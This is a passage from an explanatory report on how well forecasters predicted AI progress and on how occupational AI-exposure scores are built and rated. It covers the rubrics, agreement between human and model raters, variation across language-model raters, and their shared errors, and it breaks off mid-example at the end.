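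| Group | Length by end of 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts expected the length to more than double before the end of 2026. At that pace it would reach eight hours in 2027, yet their median date for eight hours was 2030. They may have expected progress to slow down, or the different form of the question may have changed their answers. The three groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026 but differed by nine years on the date for eight-hour tasks, so agreement over a few months is weak evidence of agreement over the longer run.

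### Forecasts that have come due

In 2016, AI researchers estimated fairly accurately how many milestones AI would reach over the next few years. Levermore checked 32 narrow tasks from that year's survey and judged that the respondents had expected about nine to be feasible within five and a half years. He counted ten that were, with a plausible range of 7 to 15 because some of the judgements were subjective.

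Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, according to Levermore's corrected version. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it all to come sooner by the same factor.

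The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28 per cent chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method was a little unfair to the researchers, since he usually rounded their forecasts down to the nearest probability they had stated. Their ranking of the tasks contained some information, because shuffling the forecasts among the tasks made the score much worse. Levermore thought that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

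Individual forecasts could be wrong by years. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of beating the human benchmark on Atari games by late 2033. In March 2020, the AI company DeepMind published a system that did so. Researchers asked the same question about six months earlier, in autumn 2019, still said 2024.

Forecasts made in 2022 were too cautious about AI. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

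| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lie behind all four mistakes, so the mistakes are not independent. But the forecasters greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Over all 38 questions that have come due, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

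A survey about the end of 2025 came much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results about a year later:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
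| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of these respondents had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, were early in their careers rather than established experts, and expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better than people by 2030. Some also had the advantage of answering later. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the top FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent, and the organisers updated the figures that respondents saw.

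The good results could be due to the short horizon, the kind of people who took part or the extra information, and the survey can't separate these. Optimism by itself doesn't seem to have helped, since respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than the rest. Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined USD 16 billion a year, but the actual figure was USD 30.4 billion.

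Forecasts about research mathematics moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years. They gave it the same chance of solving long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050.

In an earlier survey, in November 2025, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a median 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This was an easier standard, and the two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show how far anybody changed their mind.

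### What the OECD's raters expected of 2026

The OECD's raters also made forecasts for 2026. In 2016 three of the eleven rated what AI would be able to do ten years later, and in 2021 all eleven did so for five years later. (Nobody in 2016 made a forecast for 2021, so the 2021 ratings can't serve as a check on the earlier group.) These are the shares of questions that a majority expected AI to answer in 2026:

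| Questions | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 40% | 100% |

The three raters who made forecasts in 2016, Ernest Davis, Kenneth Forbus and Arthur Graesser, were also the most sceptical about AI's numeracy at the time. Their forecast of 40 per cent for the hardest numeracy questions in 2026 was lower than the whole group's rating of AI in 2016, so the choice of raters affected the results more than ten years of expected progress did.

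No results for a 2026 model on the PIAAC questions appear to be public. The OECD commissioned tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA school questions in 2023, but those models are too old to settle a forecast about 2026. More recent results are from tests on much harder mathematics. A system that can reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad should have no trouble multiplying a saleswoman's miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance, so the 2016 forecast for numeracy was very probably too low.

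It is less certain that AI can now answer every question, as the 2021 majority expected. Some questions involve counting half-hidden bottles in a photograph or reading a value off a map, which Olympiad problems don't test. OSWorld comes closer, because its tasks involve finding things on a screen and clicking on them. The best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6 per cent.

Anyone who runs the test must also decide what counts as success. The forecast of 100 per cent means that most raters said yes to each question, not that they expected a perfect score. A model that had a 97 per cent chance of answering each of the 113 questions correctly, independently of the others, would get about 110 right on average but have only a 3 per cent chance of getting them all right.

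## What do ratings of job tasks measure?

Economists who study how AI may affect work often start from O\*NET's one-line task statements. A casino cashier, for example, has to "cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons". Raters judge each line, and researchers average the judgements into an exposure score for the occupation. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. The paper's raters judged whether AI would save a worker time on each task, not whether AI could do the task.

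### From a line of text to a score

Eloundou and colleagues told raters to imagine a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the usual software for the job and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The imagined model handles only text, takes in at most 2,000 words of context, and knows nothing about the past year unless the worker supplies it. Each task gets one of four labels:

- **E1:** the model alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes at equal quality.
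- **E2:** the model alone might not, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would.
- **E3:** the worker would also need a system that can read and create images.
- **E0:** none of these would save enough time.

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as in-person demonstrations, count as E0 by rule. The researchers merge E3 into E2 in their analysis.

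Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are neither. The three published measures are then:

α = share of E1 = 0.3

β = share of E1 + ½ × share of E2 = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

ζ = share of E1 + share of E2 = 0.7

Later users often call the third measure gamma. β counts tasks that need new software as half, to reflect the extra investment that the software requires. A β of 0.5 can therefore describe a job in which a chatbot already speeds up half of the tasks and does nothing for the rest, or one in which every task depends on software that nobody has written yet.

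O\*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks twice the weight. If the three E1 tasks above were supplemental and the other seven core, the weights would total 17 and the measures would fall to 3/17 = 0.18, 7/17 = 0.41 and 11/17 = 0.65.

The estimated share of workers exposed depends heavily on the measure. On the human ratings, 3 per cent of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49 per cent do once additional software and image systems count. Raters had to imagine these additional tools and had no budget or deadline to consider, so an E2 label in effect allows unlimited time and money for preparation.

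### Saving time and working unaided

Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to process a typed travel reimbursement form. A chatbot drafts the calculation in seconds, and the clerk spends four minutes checking and correcting it. The task takes 60 per cent less time, so it counts as E1. It would still count as E1 if the chatbot got one total in three wrong, as long as the clerk could find and fix the mistakes quickly.

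AI may also be able to do a task that counts as unexposed. If the clerk's existing software already processes the form in thirty seconds, a chatbot has little time left to save. The two questions amount to different conditions:

exposure: (time with AI, including checking) / (time without AI) ≤ 0.5

capability: (chance that AI succeeds without help) ≥ (required success rate)

Neither condition implies the other. Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters worked examples that show the difference. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, even though a doctor still has to make the final decision. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the dispute, even though many people would first have to agree to work that way.

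The researchers report that, in their own trial labelling, halving the time a task takes corresponded closely to a model doing the core of the task or nearly all of it. That would make asking whether a model can halve the time more like asking whether it can do the task, but they give no figures. A worker may also still have to do the part that the model can't. The researchers say that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

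### Who rated the tasks, and did they agree?

The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew what language models could do, but Eloundou and colleagues concede that the raters came from too narrow a range of occupations to judge unfamiliar work well.

O\*NET links its 19,265 tasks to 2,087 broader activities. The raters labelled all of the activities but only a minority of the tasks, and the researchers used the activity labels to score the tasks. The raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. For instance, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing a cheque at the counter and an online merchant emailing a receipt, and a single label can't suit both. The researchers collected more labels where they found large disagreements.

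The paper does not report how often two people gave the same label. It compares the human labels with those from GPT-4, which used a slightly different version of the rubric. On whether a task was E1, the two sources agreed 80.8 per cent of the time. That sounds high, but people put about 15 per cent of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 about 14 per cent, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly

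(0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) ≈ 0.23

These figures imply approximately the following split for every 100 tasks:

| | GPT-4: E1 | GPT-4: not E1 |
|---|---|---|
| People: E1 | 5 | 10 |
| People: not E1 | 9 | 76 |

On average, people and GPT-4 each labelled about 15 per cent of tasks E1, but GPT-4 gave that label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that either identified the right tasks.

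Agreement was much higher on whether a task was exposed at all, either by the model alone or with added software. Raw agreement was 82.1 per cent, and kappa works out at about 0.64 because the answers were more evenly split. The main difficulty was apparently deciding whether a task needed extra software. Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements rigorously, but they noticed that they recurred on three kinds of task: those where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings; those where rules or norms call for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling; and those that existing technology already automates.

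### Other questions about the same jobs

For their influential study of automation, which first appeared in 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label 70 whole occupations as automatable or not. The experts labelled only occupations they felt very confident about, and a statistical model trained on those labels estimated the rest. Because the model had to extend their judgements from easy cases to hard ones, even perfect agreement among the experts would be little evidence about most jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares the study with more recent measures.

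A yes-or-no rating of a whole occupation also covers a very wide range of tasks, because a single task that a machine cannot do should make the answer no.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans took a less direct route. They used crowd ratings of how closely applications of AI, such as image recognition, relate to human abilities, such as reading comprehension. They then combined these with O\*NET's information on which abilities each occupation needs. Suppose the crowd's ratings link AI to reading comprehension at 0.8 and to steady hands at 0.2, and an occupation relies on comprehension three times as much. Its score would be

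(3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65

The researchers standardise the results, so a published score shows how an occupation compares with the average, not what share of its tasks AI can do. No rater considered any task. Like the OECD's capability score for hairdressing, the score can be high even if AI lacks an ability the job requires.

Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, points out that neither this index nor the one by Eloundou and colleagues measures whether anyone has deployed AI or lost a job. Both also rely on O\*NET, so similar results from the two are not independent evidence.

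A more recent scale comes much closer to rating capability. In *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 19,265 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 100 in June 2026. A score of 100 means that a current frontier language model with typical tools can do the task as stated, end to end, at a professional standard. Laws, licences and costs don't affect the score. Computing payment schedules scored 95 and reviewing manuscripts for publication 82, while visiting patients to check on their nursing care scored 5 and cleaning shelves 2.

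Gan's scale specifies the kind of system, the standard and the date, but its middle is ambiguous. A score of 50 can mean that AI finishes part of the task or that a person has to be heavily involved. As with β, very different occupations can have the same average of 0.5.

| Measure | Rater | What the rater judged |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Experts | Is this occupation automatable? |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Crowd | How closely does this AI application relate to this human ability? |
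| Eloundou and colleagues | Researchers and annotators, GPT-4 | Would AI at least halve the time this task takes? |
| Gan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Can AI do this task end to end at a professional standard? |

Gan also had four people rate whether each of 200 of the tasks consists mainly of producing something, such as drafting a report, or of judging something, such as approving one. These ratings don't test the capability scores, which Gan compares only with the exposure scores and with records of what people use Claude for.

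The four coders' answers still show how differently people can read a one-line task. Two coders differed by 24 points on average on the 100-point scale, and their scores had a mean correlation of 0.52. The reliability of a single coder was 0.48, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between tasks. Averaging helps, according to the standard formula for the reliability of k raters:

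reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.48 and four coders, this gives 0.79, which matches Gan's figure. Reaching 0.9 would take about ten coders. Averaging the tasks in an occupation also cancels some errors, but not a coder's general tendency to score high or low. The four coders' averages ranged from 55.5 to 74.3. People might agree less about capability, because judging it also requires knowledge of AI, or they might agree more, because so many O\*NET tasks are plainly physical.

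### Where workers and experts part

Eloundou and colleagues thought that good labels would need raters who do the jobs or know them in depth. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, partly met this standard in its 2025 index. In *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues surveyed 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each person rated 35 tasks on a slider from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). After the researchers removed unusable answers, they had 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task.

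Few of these people were rating their own work. The survey sorted workers into nine broad groups, such as managers, professionals and clerical workers, and gave them tasks from anywhere in their group. An accountant could have to rate an actor's task of developing an artistic concept for a role. For 91.5 per cent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI and another quarter used it only a few times a year, so the researchers gave everyone a short explanation of what it could do.

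Respondents tended to give higher ratings if they did a similar task themselves, used generative AI often, or expected it to transform their occupation. Gmyrek and colleagues chose not to give these respondents' ratings more weight. They point out that someone who expects their profession to change completely may be well informed or simply anxious.

Next, specialists from the ILO, a Polish research institute and the Polish labour ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks. The researchers chose these specialists for their knowledge of work rather than of AI engineering, because they believe technologists tend to overrate what machines can do in real workplaces. They cite early predictions that machines would take over garment production, which underestimated how hard soft fabric is for machines to stitch.

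These are some of the largest changes that the experts made, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Workers' average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Installing industrial robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Making estimates for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of classes with children | 0.16 | 0.43 |

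The experts consistently lowered the scores for manual tasks, but they raised some scores for clerical and professional tasks and lowered others. The true gap between experts and workers may be wider than the measured gap, because the experts saw the workers' average before giving their own score, and an expert with no strong opinion could leave it unchanged.

Gmyrek and colleagues attribute the pattern to what generative AI can and cannot do. It cannot handle a welding torch but is good at structured paperwork, and workers who had hardly used it could easily underrate how well it does this. The survey's wording may also explain the ratings of manual tasks. The question asked how far "artificial intelligence" could automate each task, and only the labels on the slider specified generative AI. If a worker pictured a welding robot and an expert pictured ChatGPT, their answers of 43 and 5 could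 both be reasonable.

Careless answers probably weren't the main reason welding averaged 43. Random slider positions average 50, so they raise a low average. But if all the careful raters had put welding at 5, about 84 per cent of the group would have had to answer at random to produce that average.

For the ILO's final index, the researchers gave two language models both groups' average scores for each task, asked each model for a compromise score, and averaged the two results.

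Researchers at Stanford asked workers and experts different questions. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, draws on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts and covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers said whether they wanted AI to take over a task and how much human involvement they preferred. The experts assessed what AI could do. Combining the answers sorts the tasks into four zones:

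| | Workers want automation | Workers do not want it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable | Both favour automation | "Red light" |
| AI is not yet capable | Capability lags behind demand | Neither favours automation |

A task can be red-light even if workers and experts agree about the technology, because the workers might want to keep a task they enjoy or think a person should do. The gap between the two groups therefore measures something different from the gap in the ILO's study, where both groups scored the potential for automation.

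Workers' wishes may still influence their judgement of what is possible. Giving them something more concrete than a description may help. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, for example, workers rated a model's actual response to a task by how a manager would view it.

### Old scores and new uses

*AI Exposure Scores*, by Lund and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, criticizes how researchers and policy analysts have used the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Lund and colleagues regard the original work as a real contribution, but they object that people now apply scores made for the language models of early 2023 to later systems, other countries and questions the scores were not designed to answer.

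They measure AI's progress with an index of model performance from the research group Epoch AI. The index rose by 26 per cent over the three years they cover, but that figure is hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. The rubric itself is better evidence of progress, because anyone who used it today would have to picture OpenAI's most powerful model and also assume that it can take in only 2,000 words and look nothing up.

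In 2023, summarising a long report or finding a recent fact was a reason to label a task E2. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so many of those tasks would now be labelled E1. The average occupation had an α of 0.14 and a ζ of 0.46 on the human ratings, and α has probably since risen much of the way to 0.46. The scores should have changed least for the 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, such as dishwashers and stonemasons.

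The ranking of occupations may have held up better than the absolute scores. Gan reports a correlation of 0.80 between exposure scores from early 2023 and the 2026 capability scores among white-collar occupations, although language models produced both sets of scores.

To use the scores abroad, researchers must match American job categories to foreign ones. Lund and colleagues describe a Danish study of chatbot use that could include only occupations with a clear American equivalent, and a British study that had to assume that British and American occupations were equivalent. They also point out that O\*NET has no category for data workers, who help to build AI systems and often live in poorer countries.

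The ILO's index uses ratings of Polish tasks instead of the American task list, but it still relies on one country's tasks to help estimate exposure around the world. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because they rate what is technically feasible, which should depend less on the country. But a job with the same title may consist of different tasks in another country. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) instead rates exposure separately for each country and distinguishes replacing workers from assisting them.

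People also describe the question differently when they reuse the scores. Gmyrek and colleagues describe the 2023 ratings as a survey of 70 AI experts on the potential for automating tasks, but the original paper describes no such survey. Steele and Cruz describe a later version of the scores as the share of a job's tasks that a language model can fully automate. Even Lund and colleagues define exposure in one place as the share of tasks a model can assist with, but say elsewhere that the scores were designed to answer "can GPT-4 perform economically valuable tasks?"

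Policy makers usually want to know other things, such as which workers will need help, and exposure is a poor guide to that. Lund and colleagues cite research by Manning, one of the original team, which found that people in highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills, so they can often cope better with losing a job.

Eloundou and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They warned that their results might not apply outside the United States, that new capabilities could overturn their ratings, and that models might do worse in practice than in theory on complex, open-ended work. They called the 50 per cent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They also noticed that ignoring how much each task matters to a job gave some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

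Their most serious concession is that a task list might not capture everything a job requires. If it doesn't, they wrote, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". That is too harsh on the individual ratings, because a model may still halve the time it takes to write a letter even if O\*NET leaves out half of what a secretary does. But it is a fair warning about the occupation scores, because they average only the listed tasks.

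## Can language models replace human raters?

Gmyrek and colleagues needed 1,640 people to rate 2,861 tasks, and O\*NET lists almost seven times as many tasks. A language model can rate the whole list, and researchers can run it again whenever they change the question. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) had three small open models rate 19,281 O\*NET tasks and give reasons for their scores. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to score tasks from Chinese job adverts.

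Researchers often justify using a language model's ratings by showing that they agree with people's. High agreement would mean that the model can replace those particular people, but both could still be wrong about AI, because both may depend on the same articles about which jobs AI can do. Low agreement wouldn't prove the model wrong, because the human labels can be a weak standard, as they are in *GPTs are GPTs* for occupations that the raters didn't know.

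### One rubric, three models

Another check is to compare models with one another. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same O\*NET tasks and the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that these means ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that the models agreed on 57 to 73 per cent of the task labels. All three models came out in 2025, so progress in AI between their releases is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

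The gap is wider for jobs at high risk. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3 per cent of occupations as high-risk and another rated 51 per cent that way. The figures are easy to confuse. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives 14 to 51 per cent as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, but the university describes the same range as the share of an average job's tasks.

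Ratings for some occupations differed widely between models. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10 per cent exposed according to GPT-4's original ratings, just over 50 per cent according to GPT-5's and 80 per cent according to Claude's. Claude also rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

The largest disagreements were about supervisors and occupations that mix mental and physical work. *AI Exposure Scores* suggests these jobs depend on judgement and relationships that a task list leaves out. Another possible reason is that their tasks are closer to the cutoff. A strict rater and a lenient one will both say a chatbot speeds up writing a summary and doesn't speed up stacking boxes, but they may disagree about planning a team's shifts.

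Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate how AI had affected employment. The size of the estimate for individual workers varied 2.4-fold across models. The estimate for counties ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to a statistically insignificant rise. In a summary for IZA World of Labor, Yin writes that one model predicted job losses and another predicted gains. That is too strong, since an insignificant rise is also compatible with no effect.

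### Same order, different level

Two raters can put tasks in almost the same order and still disagree about how much AI can do. Suppose two models score five tasks in an accounts office from 0 to 100:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up a typed travel form | 60 | 95 |
| Draft a reminder letter | 45 | 70 |
| Check an invoice against an order | 40 | 80 |
| Train a new clerk | 20 | 55 |
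| Carry files to the archive | 5 | 10 |

The two models rank the five tasks in the same order except for swapping the letter and the invoice, so their rank correlation is 0.9. But model A's scores average 34 and model B's average 62, and A scores one task above 50 while B scores four. The choice of model would therefore make little difference to deciding which tasks to automate first, but it would change the estimated share of tasks that AI affects from one in five to four in five.

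Two raters can also agree less often when one is stricter than the other. Suppose the only labels are yes and no, and one model labels 14 of 100 tasks yes while another labels 51 yes. Even if the 51 include all 14, the models disagree about 37 tasks, so their agreement can't exceed 63 per cent. Yin and colleagues used a rubric with more than two labels, so this limit doesn't apply exactly. Still, much of the disagreement they found may be about how strict to be rather than which tasks suit AI.

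However, a difference in the overall level of the scores can't explain the county result. Adding 20 points to every score leaves a standard regression estimate unchanged, and multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the estimate's size but not its sign. For the sign to flip, the scores must also differ in their order or relative spacing.

It is less clear how much the models' rankings differ. Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that they "barely correlate", which probably overstates the problem, at least for occupation averages. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, report correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 between the scores of GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 across 682 occupations. Scores that correlate this strongly would rarely produce unrelated rankings.

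Ogut and Yin also used each model's scores, with survey data containing 8.9 million observations of American workers, to estimate how employment changed after 2022. All four estimates were negative and similar, from −0.20 to −0.26 on their scale. When they left out the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, the overall estimate became slightly positive and statistically insignificant. The choice of years therefore affected the estimates more than the choice among these four models.

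### Nine models rate British jobs

The most thorough study of how models differ is *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), whose latest version uses data up to mid-2026. Its raters were five models from OpenAI, three from Google, and GLM 5.2. Each model rated 44 work activities, such as writing long documents or solving problems, in each of 25 groups of occupations, or 1,100 combinations. The rubric resembled the one in *GPTs are GPTs*, but a task counted as exposed if AI saved a quarter of the time, and the model gave a probability for each label. The researchers then weighted each activity by how important British workers had said it was in their own jobs.

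The nine models produced similar rankings. The rank correlation between any two was between 0.74 and 0.92, and all nine put physical strength and stamina in the last two places. But the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model.

This range is wide compared with that of the models' average scores, which ran only from 0.29 to 0.46. A job's score averages many activities, so most jobs have similar scores, and a small shift in the average can move many of them past 0.5. If job scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, moving the average from 0.29 to 0.46 raises the share above 0.5 from 0.4 to 31 per cent. Changing the rubric has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half of the time instead of a quarter, the share above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 per cent, while the order of the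 jobs hardly changed.

They also measured how well one rating reproduces the order of the 1,100 combinations when a single feature of the process changes:

| What changed | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random variation between runs (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Random variation between runs (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
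| Version of Google's model | 0.745 |

Getting stable answers from five runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that another model would agree. Updating a model can change the ratings as much as switching to a competitor's. Averaging across models makes the ranking of jobs more reliable, with reliability rising from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for the average of all nine. Henseke and colleagues use only each job's rank in the rest of their analysis, because the level of the ratings depends so heavily on the model.

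Human raters also differ in the overall level of their ratings, as Gan's four coders did, so such differences between models are a poor reason to prefer a few people to a few models.

### Carrying the disagreement into the estimates

An economist who picks one model and reports an ordinary margin of error hides the fact that another model might have given a different result. Henseke and colleagues instead run every analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and report the whole range. They also combine the nine estimates using a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

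total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/m) × variance between raters' estimates

Here m is the number of raters. The first term is the usual uncertainty from surveying only some workers, and the second grows when the results differ from rater to rater.

In one application, pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2 per cent relative to pay in less exposed ones after 2022. All nine models gave a negative estimate, and the differences between them accounted for only about a twentieth of the total variance. Including those differences widens the margin of error by about 3 per cent. The pay result is therefore robust to the choice of model, but it doesn't show that AI caused the decline, which had begun before ChatGPT came out.

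The results for online job adverts were much less stable. With all nine sets of scores, adverts fell in more exposed occupations relative to others. But when Henseke and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in jobs people can do from home, the scores from seven models gave significant positive estimates, those from the other two gave small negative ones, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

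Differences between models made up 92 per cent of the variance before the adjustment and 98 per cent after it. A margin of error that ignored them would have been about three and a half times too narrow in the first case and seven times in the second. A very large data set reduces sampling error but not the error from the choice of rater, so the largest studies can understate their margins of error the most.

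Rubin's formula suits a random sample of possible answers, but Henseke and colleagues chose the nine models deliberately. They treat the combined margin of error as a rough summary and warn that it can't reveal a mistake all the models make.

### Errors that more models cannot remove

Henseke and colleagues break each rating down roughly like this:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + error specific to this model

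Averaging over many models shrinks the last term but not the shared error. A reliability of 0.96 can't rule out a shared error, because nine models that are wrong in the same way still agree with each other.

Old information may be one source of shared error. A model learns about AI from text written before its training ended, so it may know little about later systems, including itself. This should make it underrate current AI. If so, the recent news about AI that models received in the experiment by Mouchel and colleagues should have raised their scores, but the scores fell. This is a weak test because the models also received other material, which could have lowered the scores by more than the news raised them.

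Newer models could have the opposite problem. Their training data include reports of how people already use AI, so a high rating may partly reflect how common a use already is. Their ratings could therefore be accurate for tasks that people often discuss but too low for obscure tasks that AI could do equally well.

Changes in the rater also make it hard to track progress by repeating a survey with the latest model:

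change in score = change in AI + change in the rater

The rise in the economists' score from 10 per cent to just over 50 combines progress in AI with differences between the raters. If GPT-5 had kept to the 2023 rubric's limits on the imagined model, none of the rise would have reflected progress in AI. A researcher could separate the two by having the old and new models rate the same description of an AI system, since any difference would then come from the raters.

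Models may also share errors because developers train them on much of the same text. Models from the same company would probably share the most, but the evidence is mixed. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had three models score 114 work tasks. The scores of two Claude models correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.41 and 0.31 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In the larger British study, versions of Gemini differed from one another about as much as models from different companies did. Even where models from one company agree more closely, they could be making the same mistakes.

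Ogut and Yin looked for shared errors by estimating what their four models' scores had in common and removing it. The remaining parts of the scores were almost uncorrelated, with correlations below 0.1 for every pair of models. This is good evidence that no two of the models share a large error that the other two lack. The method can't detect an error common to all four, because removing what the scores had in common would also remove that error.

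The models may agree largely because they all rate mental work as more exposed to AI than manual work. Ogut and Yin combined 232 of O\*NET's job characteristics, such as reading comprehension and physical strength, into one measure that runs from manual to mental work. The measure used no ratings of AI, yet its rank correlation with the models' combined score was 0.84. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, likewise concludes that GPT-4's original exposure scores largely relabel the mental content of jobs. Language models do handle desk work better than manual work, but raters who all rely on this rule of thumb will agree closely even if they don't know which kinds of desk work AI does well.

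A model may also misjudge systems like itself. Henseke and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured their own outputs when acting as judges. Rating a task is different, because the model has no output to inspect and must predict how well a system would do. The scores for economists don't suggest simple favouritism, since the rubric is about OpenAI's best model and Claude gave a higher score than GPT-5 did, but one occupation is very little evidence. Yin and colleagues object that the whole approach is circular, because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. This is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't show whether the ratings are too high or too low.

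Workers' reports of using AI provide some outside evidence. In the British data, a worker who reported using AI had about a 72 per cent chance of having a higher exposure score than one who didn't. Henseke and colleagues point out that public discussion could influence both the scores and the workers' reports. If newspapers often write about AI that solves problems, models may rate problem solving as more exposed, and workers may be quicker to call their problem-solving software AI, while not thinking of a grammar checker as AI.

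### What goes wrong when people are the standard

To compare a model with human raters, researchers usually collect several human answers to each item, treat the most common one as correct and count how often the model matches it. This works if each item has one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when more than one answer is reasonable.

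Whether AI can process travel forms is a question of this kind, because the answer depends on the task scope. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are as ambiguous as this, and most people answer "no" to them when they have to choose. Two models then rate all 100 tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 60 clear tasks | 48 | 60 |
| Answer on the 40 ambiguous tasks | No | Yes |
| Agreement with the most common human answer | 88% | 60% |
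| Unreasonable answers | 12 | 0 |

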